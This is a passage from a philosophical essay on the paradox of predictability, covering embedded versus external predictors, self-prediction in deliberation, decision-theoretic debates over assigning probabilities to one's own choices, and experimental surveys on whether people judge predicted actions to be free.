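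Suppose that Laplace's intelligence, with its complete knowledge and unlimited power to calculate, tries to predict the box's behaviour. If determinism is true, it should be able to work out which light will come on at noon. But it has to tell the box its answer at 11:59, and whatever it says, the box will show the other colour. This is the paradox of predictability. Karl Popper made a similar point about the limits of prediction in 1950, and Michael Scriven introduced the contrary agent in 1965.

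Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers reduced the puzzle to a few equations in 2010. Let P be the prediction and A the action, each of which is either 0 or 1. The device works by the rule

A = not-P,

and the predictor succeeds only if

P = A.

The device does 1 if the predictor prints 0, and 0 if it prints 1. A correct printed prediction P would therefore have to satisfy P = not-P, which has no solution.

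Suppose the predictor is a machine that prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Then it will print 0 and the device will do 1, and in a deterministic world the past and the laws of nature have fixed both events. An observer outside the universe could correctly forecast that the device will do 1. Even the predictor could compute that it is about to print 0 and that the device will then do 1. But it can't correctly announce this by printing 1, because the device would then do 0.

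Rummens and Cuypers therefore distinguish an external predictor, which is outside the universe it predicts, from an embedded one, which is a physical part of it. In a deterministic universe, the initial state fixes both P and A. An external predictor's forecast is a third quantity, which the predictor can set equal to A. An embedded predictor's forecast is P itself, which is already fixed and may not equal A. Determinism guarantees that an external predictor could predict everything, but not that anyone inside the universe could.

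The external observer also can't reveal its prediction inside the universe without making it false. If it sent in a note containing the prediction, the note would be a physical event like any other, and the box would show the opposite of the prediction.

### More knowledge and more speed

Even if the embedded predictor knows every wire in the box, it fails because the equations have no solution. The predictor might start with "red", see that the box would then show green, switch to "green", see that the box would then show red, and so on. A faster predictor would only switch more often. It could succeed if it could wait until the box had no time left to react, but that would hardly be predicting, and a fixed deadline such as 11:59 rules it out.

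Most revealed predictions are less hopeless. With two options, there are only four ways in which an action can depend on the prediction.

| How the action depends on the prediction | Action if told 0 | Action if told 1 | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same as the prediction | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Opposite of the prediction | 1 | 0 | None |

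1 stands for resigning. If Ana would resign whatever the note said, she belongs in the second row, and her friend can show her a correct prediction without making it false. Someone who does whatever a fortune-teller says belongs in the third row, where any prediction comes true once the person is told it. The last row is the only one where no prediction can be correct once the person is told it.

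Forecasts of the tides in New Zealand have no noticeable effect on the tides. Ismael points out that an election forecast, by contrast, can influence who votes, and that any person "with a mind to be disagreeable" can prove a prediction about her wrong once she hears it. But the paradox doesn't depend on anything peculiar to human beings, since the box has no mind.

### What goes wrong when they meet?

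The box is plainly possible, and determinism seems to allow a perfect predictor. If it does, it is strange that the two can't both work properly when brought together. Philosophers disagree about how to explain this, and about whether it needs explaining.

Ismael argues that determinism does not imply that a perfect predictor could exist inside the world. Only the total state of the world fixes the future, and no part of the world can have information about all of it. In a Newtonian universe, the predictor could collect facts for ever, but it would also need to know that it had left nothing out, since one unlisted object could change what happens next. In a relativistic universe, the speed of light also limits what the predictor can know, as it did for the goddess Diana, who could not have known about a distant civilisation's message. If a burst of radiation starts 10 million kilometres away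 at 11:59, it will reach the box about 33 seconds later, and the predictor could not have received any signal about it by 11:59. The predictor could not have worked it out from earlier events either, because the burst may depend on things still further away that the predictor also has no information about.

This is a good argument against perfect predictors, but it doesn't explain the failure with the box. Anyone who knows which word will be said to the box can easily predict what it will do, and a distant burst of radiation has nothing to do with the failure. Ismael's second explanation fits better. The predictor can't calculate which light will come on without taking its own prediction into account, and that prediction interferes with the result.

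Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that the paradox doesn't depend on knowledge. A predictor that can't know the total state of the world might still guess it and calculate correctly from the true laws. Its prediction should then be right, but the box would still make it wrong, so a limit on knowledge can't explain the failure.

Dorst's own explanation relies on the Humean view that laws only summarise what happens. On this view, the failed prediction is one of the events that the laws summarise, so no true summary could have led to it. Dorst compares the predictor to someone who has to name a tune by playing a note on the same piano. The note becomes part of the tune, and if the code for naming tunes is rigged, the answer will always be wrong. If the laws instead already exist and govern what happens, Dorst sees no comparable reason why the predictor must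 be mistaken about them.

However, Dorst accepts that this explanation works only if the future doesn't exist yet, because otherwise there is already a fact about what the complete summary contains. That view of time is hard to reconcile with relativity, and few Humeans hold it.

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think the puzzle can be resolved without ruling out perfect predictors. In their everyday example, somebody says, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because you hear this, you will choose not to have eggs." The statement contradicts itself, so nobody could make it true, and we can see this without a theory of physics or of laws. Similarly, if a predictor tells the box its answer, either the box malfunctions or the predictor isn't perfect.

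Dorst agrees that nobody owes us an explanation but thinks we should prefer to have one, much as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true. In one of Dorst's stories, Avi makes an educated guess about the laws and the past state of the world. Her colleague Trey plans to build a box, calculate what her guess implies about it, and feed the box the result. Avi should now be less confident in her guess, which is odd because Trey's plans seem to have nothing to do with the laws of nature. Garrett and Joaquin's approach can account for this. If Avi's guess is right, something will stop Trey from carrying out his plan, so evidence that he will succeed is evidence that she is wrong.

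### Calculating one's own future

Dorst's lucky guesser may fail for the simpler reason that it can't complete the calculation. Syrakos considers a computer that tries to simulate, in small time steps, a room containing both itself and a device of this kind. Applied to the box, the simulation runs smoothly until 11:59, when the computer's later self will say a colour. Which colour it says depends on what the simulation shows for noon, which it hasn't reached yet. The computer could provisionally assume red, but then its later self would say "red" and the box would show green. If it changed the assumption to green, the box would show red, and so on without end. So even with the right laws and starting state, the computer never gets an answer to announce.

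Syrakos also argues that a computer couldn't predict itself completely even without the box. If each of its N bits of memory may affect what it does next, it needs all N to store a description of its later memory, which leaves none for anything else. It can still predict itself partially, for example by correctly displaying a message that it will restart at midnight.

Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a program H could always do this. Then somebody could write a program D that uses H to predict whether D will stop, and does the opposite. H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist. H corresponds to the predictor and D to the device. Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that, for Gijsbers, the paradox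 arises even if nobody tells the device the prediction. If the device can run the predictor's method, it can work out the prediction for itself and do the opposite. A predictor outside the universe that used the same method would fail too.

Syrakos objects that the halting problem is about what a program will *ever* do, whereas the paradox is about what the box will do at noon. Running a program for a million steps shows what it does in its first million steps.

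The objection is sound, but a version of Turing's argument works with a deadline. Suppose H takes a million steps to predict whether a program will print 0 or 1 by its two-millionth step. D can run H on itself and then print the other number in time. H is wrong about D, though anyone can find out what D prints by running it. So no method can be right about every device that can run that method first, but the device's behaviour can still be calculated in other ways.

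Takács thinks the paradox comes from self-prediction, and that contrary devices are only one way to show it. She imagines that Peter's brain is as mechanical as clockwork, and that a computer with complete information about it displays what he will decide later. The computer derived this prediction from the laws of nature and the state of Peter's brain before he read the screen. Reading the prediction changes his brain, and the new state may lead to a different decision. If the computer updates the prediction, reading the update changes his brain again. Takács concludes that nobody could ever predict their own decisions with certainty.

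That is too strong, because a change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. If Ana read on a screen that she would resign, her brain would change slightly, but her reasons might stay the same. The updated prediction would then be the same as the old one, and it would be correct.

Seth Lloyd has argued that a person can't in general find out what she will decide without doing something at least as complex as deciding. Ismael replies that even if Ana had a quick way to calculate her decision, she could treat the result as one more thing to consider, and decide against it.

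### The book of life

A person could also learn the future by reading it instead of calculating it. Dorst imagines finding a stone tablet on which God has written everything that will happen. Goldman (1968) had described a similar find in *Actions, predictions, and books of life*, and Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* reprints the passage.

Goldman finds a book in a library with his own name as its title. It describes his childhood accurately and revives memories he had lost. At 3:03 he looks up the entry for 3:03, which says that he is reading the book. He decides to prove the book wrong. He turns to the entry for 3:21, which says, "He is reading this sentence", and resolves not to read that sentence at that time. He closes the book. Later he opens it at an earlier page and loses himself in a memory. When he comes to, he misremembers the entry as being for 3:19. He sees that it is 3:21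 and concludes that he has won. He opens the book to make sure, skips a few pages and, while it is still 3:21, reads the entry for that minute, "He is reading this sentence".

The story is consistent, so a deterministic world could contain a true prediction that someone reads beforehand and tries to defeat. Goldman thought that the likeness between that world and ours suggests that ours may be deterministic too. The likeness shows that everyday experience doesn't rule out determinism, but it is hardly evidence for it.

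The book's prediction comes true only because Goldman confuses two times. He isn't fated to read the sentence, since he would not have read it if he had remembered the entry correctly. A more careful man might have kept the book shut until 3:22, in which case a true book could not have contained that entry. The author of such a book would have to find predictions for every page that would still come true after the reader had seen them, and determinism doesn't guarantee that there are any. If the reader defied predictions as reliably as the box does, and the entry were about which light he would show, no entry he read could be true.

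### Does any of this make people free?

In "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behaviour" (1965), Scriven describes a person who wants to avoid being predictable and has the same information as the predictor. She can repeat the predictor's calculation, so keeping the prediction secret doesn't help. Scriven concluded that nobody could rationally predict her choice from that information, but this confuses what the predictor can do with what the information implies. Although the predictor can't use the information to produce a correct prediction, it may still logically imply what she will do, as an external observer could see. The same is true of a machine built to act contrary to predictions, so this unpredictability isn't essentially human.

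Takács instead argues that free will requires "scientific determinism" to be false. She defines this as the view that a predictor inside the world could in principle calculate every event. The paradox does refute that view, but incompatibilists worry about determinism in the ordinary sense, which doesn't require that anyone can calculate the future.

Rummens and Cuypers make a more modest claim, that people in a deterministic world could have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over revealed predictions. A person rejects some predictions, for reasons, whereas the box rejects all of them. Suppose Ana's manager admits on Thursday that he predicted her resignation because he had been giving her dull work to drive her out. She might decide to stay and fight. If her friend showed her the note instead, she would probably resign anyway, since a friend's good guess is no reason to change her plans. Both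 reactions could be fully determined.

This is close to Fischer and Ravizza's idea that responsible people act on a way of thinking that responds to reasons. Those reasons can include a prediction and how it was made. Rummens and Cuypers only conjecture that such control is part of freedom. It can't be all there is to freedom, because an addict might defy a prediction about which chair he will sit in and still be unable to resist the drug.

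Syrakos thinks the paradox implies nothing about free will. He imagines an empty square on a sheet of paper. Someone has to predict whether the square will be empty or filled a few seconds later, but to say "empty" she must fill it, and to say "filled" she must leave it empty. Her prediction is bound to be wrong, yet nobody would conclude that the square has free will. In his view, every case of the paradox requires the predictor to do something that the laws of nature make impossible.

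He is sympathetic to libertarianism, but he doesn't think the paradox helps libertarians either. Suppose a computer simulates his body and predicts that in two minutes he will go to the fridge. He reads the prediction and stays at his desk for an hour instead. This doesn't violate the laws of physics, because the computer predicted what he would do if nobody told him anything.

Syrakos is right that the paradox does not affect the consequence argument. If determinism is true, the past and the laws also fixed how Ana would react to the note, and an incompatibilist will say that she had no choice about that. But the paradox does give us an answer to one common fear about determinism, that we would find ourselves doing what was predicted however hard we tried not to. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) imagines that someone who claims to know all the laws and the initial state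 of the universe tells you what you are about to do, and that your policy is to do the opposite. Most people think that nothing need stop them from doing so. Ismael argues that this ability is compatible with determinism. If Ana read the note and wanted to prove her friend wrong, she could keep the letter in her bag on Friday without breaking any law of nature.

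## Can people predict their own decisions while making them?

Ana can have beliefs about Friday without her friend's note. On Monday she could say "I am going to resign" as confidently as her friend could, but on a different basis. Anscombe opened *Intention* with two statements about a speaker's own future, "I am going to be sick" and "I am going to take a walk". As with the student who says he is going to fail his exam, the difference lies in how the speaker would back up the statement. The speaker would back up the first with evidence, such as nausea, and the second with a reason for wanting a walk.

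*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) compares a player who expects to lose a match with one who has decided to throw it. Both believe they will lose, but they have answered different questions. The first has answered *whether she will lose*, which anybody can ask and which depends on evidence such as her opponent's form. The second has answered *whether to lose*, which only she can settle, by considering what she would gain or save by losing.

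Ana has decided by Monday, but on Sunday afternoon she is still making up her mind, and it is less clear whether she can know then what she will decide. Several philosophers have said that someone in her position can't, and some have used this as an argument against determinism.

### Certainty without evidence

Hampshire and Hart (1958), in *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, held that deciding makes a person certain of what she will do, without her learning anything new about herself. Before Ana decides whether to resign on Friday, she may honestly say she doesn't know what she will do. She ends her uncertainty by thinking about pay and independence, not by studying her past behavior as a biographer would. If she claimed to know from her past behavior that she would resign whatever she decided, she would be treating her resignation as something that happens to her, like a sneeze.

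This certainty has limits, since an accident could stop Ana from reaching the office, and some decisions are much harder to carry out than handing over a letter. But Hampshire and Hart seem right that people usually know what they are about to do because they have decided to do it.

### Deliberating about what one already knows

In 1962 Carl Ginet argued that decisions could not have causes. Applied to Ana, his argument was:

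1. If earlier events caused Ana's decision, she could in principle learn about them and so know what she would decide before she decided it.
2. Nobody can know what she will decide before she decides it, because she would then have nothing left to make up her mind about.
3. So earlier events did not cause Ana's decision.

Richard Taylor argued in 1964 that people cannot deliberate about what they already know they will do, which implies that a being who knew the whole future could never deliberate. Taylor also thought that anyone who deliberates believes the choice is up to her, and that determinism would make this belief false.

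Ginet's first step is doubtful. Determinism implies that the past settles Ana's decision, but not that she could find out what it will be before she makes it. Even with complete information, a predictor inside the world sometimes can't announce a correct prediction. A determinist can therefore agree that nobody knows their own decisions in advance.

Compatibilists reply that deliberation requires less than Taylor supposed, perhaps only that a person be uncertain what she will decide. Van Inwagen described a case in which uncertainty is not enough. A man is in a room with two doors and knows that one is locked, but not which. He can sensibly think about which door to try, but not about which door to leave by. Van Inwagen thought that determinists who deliberate are in the same position, since they believe that only one of their options is open.

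Derk Pereboom, following Tomis Kapitan, answers that a person must also believe that her deliberation will make the difference. If she judged an option best, she would take it for that reason. The man in the room can't believe this about either door, because the lock will hold whatever he judges. Ana can believe it about resigning and about staying. Determinism gives her no reason to doubt it, since in a deterministic world her judgement can still be one of the causes of what she does. (Pereboom is a sceptic about free will, so he isn't defending deliberation in order to rescue compatibilism.)

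Hieronymi doubts that people must be uncertain what they will do while they are deciding. Somebody with a gene that carries a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness is uncertain whether she will become ill, but if nothing she does affects the odds, she has nothing to decide. A woman who is thinking about adopting a child may be certain that she will, because her closest friend is sure of it and she trusts her friend's judgement completely. But she hasn't decided yet, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. On this view, a choice is open in the sense that matters if it depends on the person's decision, even if she is certain how she will decide.

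An opponent could say that the woman has already decided without admitting it, or that some part of her still doubts her friend. This is hard to rule out, and it is even harder to imagine her thinking seriously about adoption while being certain that she won't answer "no". But the dispute makes little difference to determinism, because even if deliberation requires uncertainty, people in a deterministic world have plenty of it.

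### Beliefs that make themselves true

In 1989 David Velleman offered an explanation of why the future seems open to a person who is deciding. Normally the evidence limits what a person may believe. If the sky is clear, Ana would be wrong to believe that it is raining. But suppose Ana is deciding whether to resign, and believing "I will resign" would help to bring about her resignation, while believing "I will stay" would help to keep her in her job. She would be right whichever she believed, because her belief would help to make itself true. Velleman called this epistemic freedom.

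Ana could have epistemic freedom even in a deterministic world, where the past settles which of the two beliefs she will adopt. Velleman thought that people are entitled to believe any of several things about their next action, and that they mistake this for a future in which several things could really happen. If so, the feeling that the future is open is not evidence against determinism.

Epistemic freedom is also limited to cases in which the belief would make itself true, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to intend to drink Kavka's toxin. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) imagine a coin with "This face has come up" written on each side. The sentence that lands face up is always true, but somebody could still have had good evidence beforehand about how the coin would land. In the same way, Ana's friend could have evidence on Sunday about which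 belief Ana will adopt. We still need to explain why Ana may set that evidence aside while she is deciding.

### Betting on one's own choice

Decision theorists, who study rational choice mathematically, have argued about whether people can or should assign probabilities to their own choices while making them. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that "deliberation crowds out prediction", in Levi's phrase. The weak version of their thesis is that a person who is choosing can't be certain she will take a particular option. The strong version is that she shouldn't assign any probability, such as 70 per cent, to taking it.

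The main argument for the strong version assumes that people's bets show how probable they think things are. If Ana thinks rain has a probability of 2/3, she should be as willing to pay $10 for a bet that returns $15 if it rains as to pay $4 for one that returns $6, because only the ratio of price to prize matters.

Suppose Ana is choosing between red and white wine at dinner. Having red instead of white is worth $4 to her. Her friend offers her a bet that she will order white.

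| Price of the bet | Prize if she orders white | Ratio of price to prize | Net gain from betting and ordering white | What Ana should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 2/3 | $5 | Take the bet and order white |
| $4 | $6 | 2/3 | $2 | Refuse the bet and order red |

Two bets on Ana's own wine order have the same ratio of price to prize, but she should take one and refuse the other. Rabinowicz uses these bets in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* to reconstruct Spohn's argument. Ana's bets reflect how much she wants each wine, not how likely she thinks she is to order it. If having a probability for something means being ready to bet on it at a certain ratio, she has no probability for her own order.

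*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) argues that a person should give no probabilities to the options she is choosing between, because otherwise she would be left with only one option. Suppose Ana prefers red wine to white. If a bet returns $10 when she orders red, she can pay up to $10 for it, order red and lose nothing. Measured by her bets, she is then certain that she will order red. Levi thinks that an option a person is certain she won't take isn't available to her, so Ana can no longer choose white, and a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out. He also concludes that Newcomb's problem, as usually presented, isn't a proper decision problem, because it gives the chooser enough information to work out such probabilities.

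### Is the bet the problem?

Rabinowicz replies that Spohn's argument assumes Ana will order white once she takes the $10 bet. If she thinks she might order red anyway out of habit, she has good reason to refuse the bet. Levi answers that this doubt doesn't arise because she is choosing the bet and the wine together, and that if she is wondering what she will order, she is no longer deliberating about it.

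Rabinowicz's more important objection is that the offer changes what it is supposed to measure, because it gives Ana a new reason to order white. Hájek makes the same point about sleep in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is almost sure he will fall asleep tonight, but if he were offered a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake in a panic. That wouldn't show that he had no opinion before the offer.

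Rabinowicz also describes a deal that avoids the problem. Ana agrees to a bet on red with price C and prize S, without knowing whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. Because she might be on either side, the deal gives her no reason to order one wine rather than the other. If her probability for red is P, then on average

- buying the bet gains her PS − C, and
- selling it gains her C − PS.

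If she is cautious and accepts only when neither side would lose on average, she will accept only if P = C/S. So if $7 is the only price she accepts for a prize of $10, she thinks it 70 per cent likely that she will order red. Rabinowicz admits that people seldom know so little about which side they will be on, but the example shows that a bet can in principle measure such a probability.

Hájek adds that the strong thesis would affect beliefs about more than the choice itself. Suppose Ana is sure that her partner will worry if and only if she resigns. Any view about how likely her partner was to worry would also be a view about how likely she was to resign, so under the thesis she couldn't have one until she had finished deliberating. And if her manager offered her another $10,000 in the middle of the week, she would naturally think that she had become more likely to stay. These are strong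 reasons to reject the thesis as a rule about what people may believe. Levi himself says that a person could have such probabilities without contradicting herself, but that they would be useless to her in choosing.

Building on Velleman, Joyce (2002) argues in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to free agency. In his view, as Ana deliberates about whether to resign, she becomes more confident that she will when resigning looks better and less confident when it looks worse, and she has decided once she is certain. But Joyce agrees with Levi that "I am likely to resign, so I should" is bad reasoning. He also thinks Ana may ignore her past record while she deliberates, because her decision will supply better evidence of what she will do. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly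 about words, since Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't.

They explain the underlying agreement by comparing questions about what we will do with questions about what we believe. If someone asks Ana whether she believes it is raining, she thinks about the weather, not her own mind. Similarly, if someone asks her on Sunday what she is going to do, she thinks about what would be best to do. She could look at what she has done before instead, but that wouldn't settle what to do.

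### Resolving against the odds

Berislav Marušić's 2015 book *Evidence and Agency* deals with cases in which people decide to do something that the evidence suggests they won't do. Suppose Ben sincerely resolves to stop smoking, though he knows that nine out of ten people who make this resolution are smoking again within a year. If he believes that he will stop, he seems to be ignoring the evidence. If he doesn't believe it, his resolution seems half-hearted.

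One answer is that Ben should believe he will probably fail but still intend to stop smoking. Anscombe thought a man could be as certain as possible that he would break down under torture and still be determined not to. On Hájek's view, Ben may give himself a 10 per cent chance and adjust it for what he knows about himself. Levi can agree, because his thesis concerns only the options a person is choosing between now, and Ben isn't yet choosing whether to accept a cigarette next spring.

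Hampshire and Hart, by contrast, hold that if Ben has really decided to stop smoking, he is certain that he will. If he still expects to fail, either he hasn't decided or he thinks his smoking is out of his control. This view fits a decision to take a walk, but it is too strict for someone who faces a year of temptation.

Velleman's idea allows Ben to believe that he will stop smoking, provided that the belief would make itself true. But suppose confidence would raise his chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent. The belief would help him but would still probably be false. He may be entitled to believe that he will refuse the cigarette in front of him, but not that he will refuse every cigarette for a year.

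Marušić thinks that Ben should believe he will stop. Because stopping is up to him, he should base that belief on whether he has good enough reason to stop. The failure rate shows how difficult stopping will be, so he should use it in making his plans and leave predictions based on it to other people. But the nine who failed could have reasoned in the same way. Still, Marušić has a point that a man who only forecasts his own failure is treating his conduct as something he observes rather than decides.

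Hieronymi thinks that Ben can use the failure rate both to predict and to plan. He can admit he is likely to fail and then throw out his cigarettes, avoid the friends he smokes with, and promise to pay a large sum if he gives in. Each precaution gives him better grounds for believing that he will succeed. But he may not argue that since he will probably fail anyway, he might as well smoke tonight. White (2020) defends a limit of this kind in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*. As Hieronymi explains it, people shouldn't use their expected weakness to justify pleasures that they would have to give up if they were stronger.

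If no precaution helps much, Hieronymi thinks the right response depends partly on who else would suffer if the person fails. Ben can keep resolving to stop smoking despite the odds if he risks only another failed attempt. But if his sister wants her asthmatic son to live with him for a year and asks whether the flat will be smoke-free, Ben should tell her how likely he is to fail, however firmly he has resolved to stop.

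## Do people still attribute free will to actions that were predicted?

Philosophers on both sides of the free-will debate have claimed that common sense supports them. Kane wrote that "most ordinary persons start out as natural incompatibilists", and William Lycan called compatibilism the default position. Hardly anyone had tested these claims until about 2005, when a few philosophers began running surveys. In several of them, people read about an action that somebody foresaw with certainty, then judged whether it was free.

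### A robbery foreseen before birth

In *Surveying Freedom* (2005), Nahmias, Morris and colleagues gave Florida State University undergraduates a story much like Laplace's. A supercomputer has complete information about the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. In 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. The researchers left out the word "determinism" because many people in earlier surveys had taken it to mean the opposite of free will.

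Most of the students thought such a computer was impossible. The researchers asked them to suppose it existed anyway, and that Jeremy didn't know about the prediction. Each student then answered one question about him. In other versions of the story, Jeremy saved a child from a burning building or went jogging.

| What Jeremy did | "He acted of his own free will" | "He deserves blame" (or praise) | "He could have chosen not to" |
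|---|---|---|---|
| Robbed the bank | 76% (16 of 21) | 83% (15 of 18) | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Saved the child | 68% (15 of 22) | 89% (16 of 18) | 38% (8 of 21) |
| Went jogging | 79% (15 of 19) | Not asked | 43% (6 of 14) |

Most students thought Jeremy acted freely, whatever he did. Fewer than half thought he could have chosen not to save the child, or not to go jogging, so some may have agreed with Frankfurt that a person can act freely without being able to choose otherwise. But different students answered the two questions, so we can't tell how many thought both that he acted freely and that he couldn't have chosen otherwise.

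The groups were very small. If 16 people in 21 give a particular answer, the true figure for similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 89 per cent. The researchers also left out students who failed a check on whether they had noticed that the story was deterministic. They admit that some of these students may have been incompatibilists who reasoned that because Jeremy was free, his world could not have been deterministic.

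Perhaps the students focused on the prediction and overlooked the laws of nature behind it. The same team tested this with two stories without a predictor, and *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2006) compares all three. In one story, a universe repeatedly restarts from the same conditions, and every time a woman named Jill decides to steal a necklace. Of those who read it, 66 per cent said she decided of her own free will and 77 per cent held her responsible. In the other, genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. One twin, raised by a selfish family, keeps a wallet he finds, and the other, raised by a kind family, returns the one he finds. Here 76 per cent said both twins acted freely.

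### Universe A and Universe B

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Nichols and Knobe suspected that the answers depend on how researchers ask the question. They described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so when John decides to have French fries at lunch, he had to make that decision. Universe B is the same, except that earlier events don't completely cause human decisions. When Mary decides to have French fries, she could have decided differently, even with exactly the same past. More than 90 per cent of the students thought our universe was more like B.

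Some students were then asked whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these, 72 per cent said he was fully morally responsible, which contradicts the majority answer in the first group.

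Nichols and Knobe suggested that people hold an incompatibilist theory, but that their anger at Bill stops them from applying it. They tested this by asking students about a rapist and a tax cheat. In Universe A, most said the rapist could be fully responsible, and most said the tax cheat could not. In Universe B, most said that either man could be. These results support the view that emotion affects people's judgement, but they don't show that emotion distorts that judgement. Emotion may be part of how people normally decide who is responsible, in which case their answer about Bill may be a better guide to what they think. When Nichols and Knobe pointed out the conflict to 19 students, 10 kept the general principle and 9 kept their judgement of Bill.

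Emotion can't be the whole explanation, since most of the Florida students thought Jeremy acted freely even when he went jogging. Nahmias and Thompson write in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* that Knobe no longer thinks strong emotion explains the difference between the two kinds of question. People don't always give incompatibilist answers to general questions either. In a sample of 330 people that matched the US population, 74 per cent agreed that people could have free will even if scientists discovered all the laws that govern human behaviour.

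In 2010, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues described the same two universes to people in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia. In all four places, most people thought that our universe resembles B and that nobody in Universe A could be fully responsible. Nahmias and Thompson point out that between a quarter and a third of people in each culture gave the minority answer. Participants answered only the general question, so the results don't show whether people everywhere would also blame Bill. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Does the average person believe in determinism, free will, and moral responsibility?* (2014), Sarkissian's team thought compatibilist answers tend to come from studies of particular cases, often upsetting ones such as a killing or a bank robbery.

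### A scanner that foresees every decision

Nahmias and Thompson used a story closer to neuroscience, similar to one Sam Harris used to argue that free will is an illusion. A woman named Jill wears a lightweight cap for a month, and scientists use it to predict every decision she makes before she is aware of it, without a mistake. They can't change what she does. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. On election day they predict that she will vote for Smith for President and Green for Governor, and she does.

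Among the 122 Georgia State University students whose answers the researchers analysed, 91 per cent agreed that Jill voted for Governor of her own free will, and 90 per cent that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12 per cent agreed that people would have no free will if such technology existed. Eighty per cent thought the technology was possible, so the Georgia students took the story more seriously than the Florida students had taken the supercomputer.

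In another version, which 166 people read, the scientists could also alter Jill's decisions without her knowing. When they did, 80 per cent said she lacked free will. When they left a decision alone, 74 per cent said she made it freely, compared with 91 per cent when the scientists had no such power. So people seem to fear manipulation much more than prediction. This is awkward for Pereboom's argument about Professor Plum, because most people seem to see a relevant difference between a manipulated person and a predictable one. That doesn't prove there is one.

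Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, found the same pattern in three experiments. In one, they made it more obvious that the mind depends on the brain. In another, mindreaders made the predictions, a setup that suggests the mind is separate from the brain. Neither change affected the results much.

### Did readers believe the prediction?

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (*Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, 2017) suspected that readers of these stories assume, without noticing, that the prediction could have failed. They gave the two stories about Jill's vote to American adults online and analysed 102 people's answers. Among those who read that the scientists only predicted her vote, 94 per cent said she chose freely. Of these, 69 per cent also said she could have voted for someone else after the brain activity used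 to predict her vote had occurred, and 84 per cent said she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her choice.

These answers, which Hume could also have given, don't necessarily show a misunderstanding, because "could have" has more than one meaning. Perhaps readers meant that Jill would have changed her mind if she had seen a reason to, and that the scientists would then have predicted this, as they did when she tried to trick them.

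Rose and colleagues therefore asked a stricter question about a simpler story, in which Jill presses a button with her left hand. They asked whether someone with exactly the same brain activity could still decide to use the right hand. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers' average agreement that this was possible was 5.2 if the scientists had only predicted Jill's choice and 3.1 if they had manipulated it. This result is much harder to explain by the meaning of "could". Other readers were asked to imagine that the universe started again just before Jill's decision. On average, they gave a 33 per cent chance that she would use her right hand this time.

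This is a serious objection to the scanner studies. If readers imagined a prediction that could have failed, we can't learn much from their answers about what they would think of one that couldn't. The objection doesn't show that readers are incompatibilists, since a person can believe that choices are open without thinking that freedom depends on it.

### The bypassing hypothesis

The incompatibilist answers may also rest on a misunderstanding. Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, argue that many people who deny freedom in a deterministic universe think nobody's beliefs, desires or decisions would make any difference there. If that were so, the past would cause Ana's resignation without involving her mind, and her week of thought would have been pointless. Like fatalism, this doesn't follow from determinism. According to the bypassing hypothesis, these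 people object to the idea that their minds make no difference, rather than to determinism or foreknowledge as such.

Several results support the hypothesis. Nahmias and Thompson report that most people made the bypassing mistake about Nichols and Knobe's general question, but that most people who read the other stories did not. In the scanner study, only 16 per cent thought that people's reasons would have no effect on what they did, and those who thought so were more likely to deny free will and responsibility. In an earlier experiment by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran, readers attributed more free will to people if the immediate causes of their actions were thoughts, desires and plans than if they were chemical reactions and neural processes. The actions were fully determined in both cases, so determinism can't explain the difference.

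Nahmias and Thompson also blame the wording of Nichols and Knobe's story. Universe B differs from Universe A only in human decision making, so readers may think that people in A don't really make decisions.

However, people may make these judgements in the opposite order, first concluding that nobody in Universe A is free and then saying that their decisions make no difference. Björnsson and Pereboom (2014), in *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing*, argue that the questions about bypassing can be read in an incompatibilist way. For example, a person might mean only that the past had already settled what the decision would be, which is what incompatibilists object to.

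Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, takes the bypassing answers at face value and concludes that people really believe determinism would destroy normal human agency. People say that in a deterministic universe a person's actions would not depend on her beliefs and values, but that a computer's output would still depend on its data and code. They also think that somebody there could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist one. The comparison with computers is good evidence that people don't misunderstand determinism in general. But Nahmias and Thompson had already suggested a reply, that a story which singles out human decisions gives readers no reason to think computers are affected.

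### Misunderstanding in both directions

In *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, Nadelhoffer, Murray and Murry (2023) report two studies of about 300 people each that tested for three mistakes. Each person answered questions about only one of the mistakes.

| Mistake about the deterministic story | Readers of the Universe A story who made it | Readers of the supercomputer story who made it |
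|---|---|---|
| People's thoughts make no difference to what they do | 91% | 43% |
| People will do what they do no matter what | 90% | 67% |
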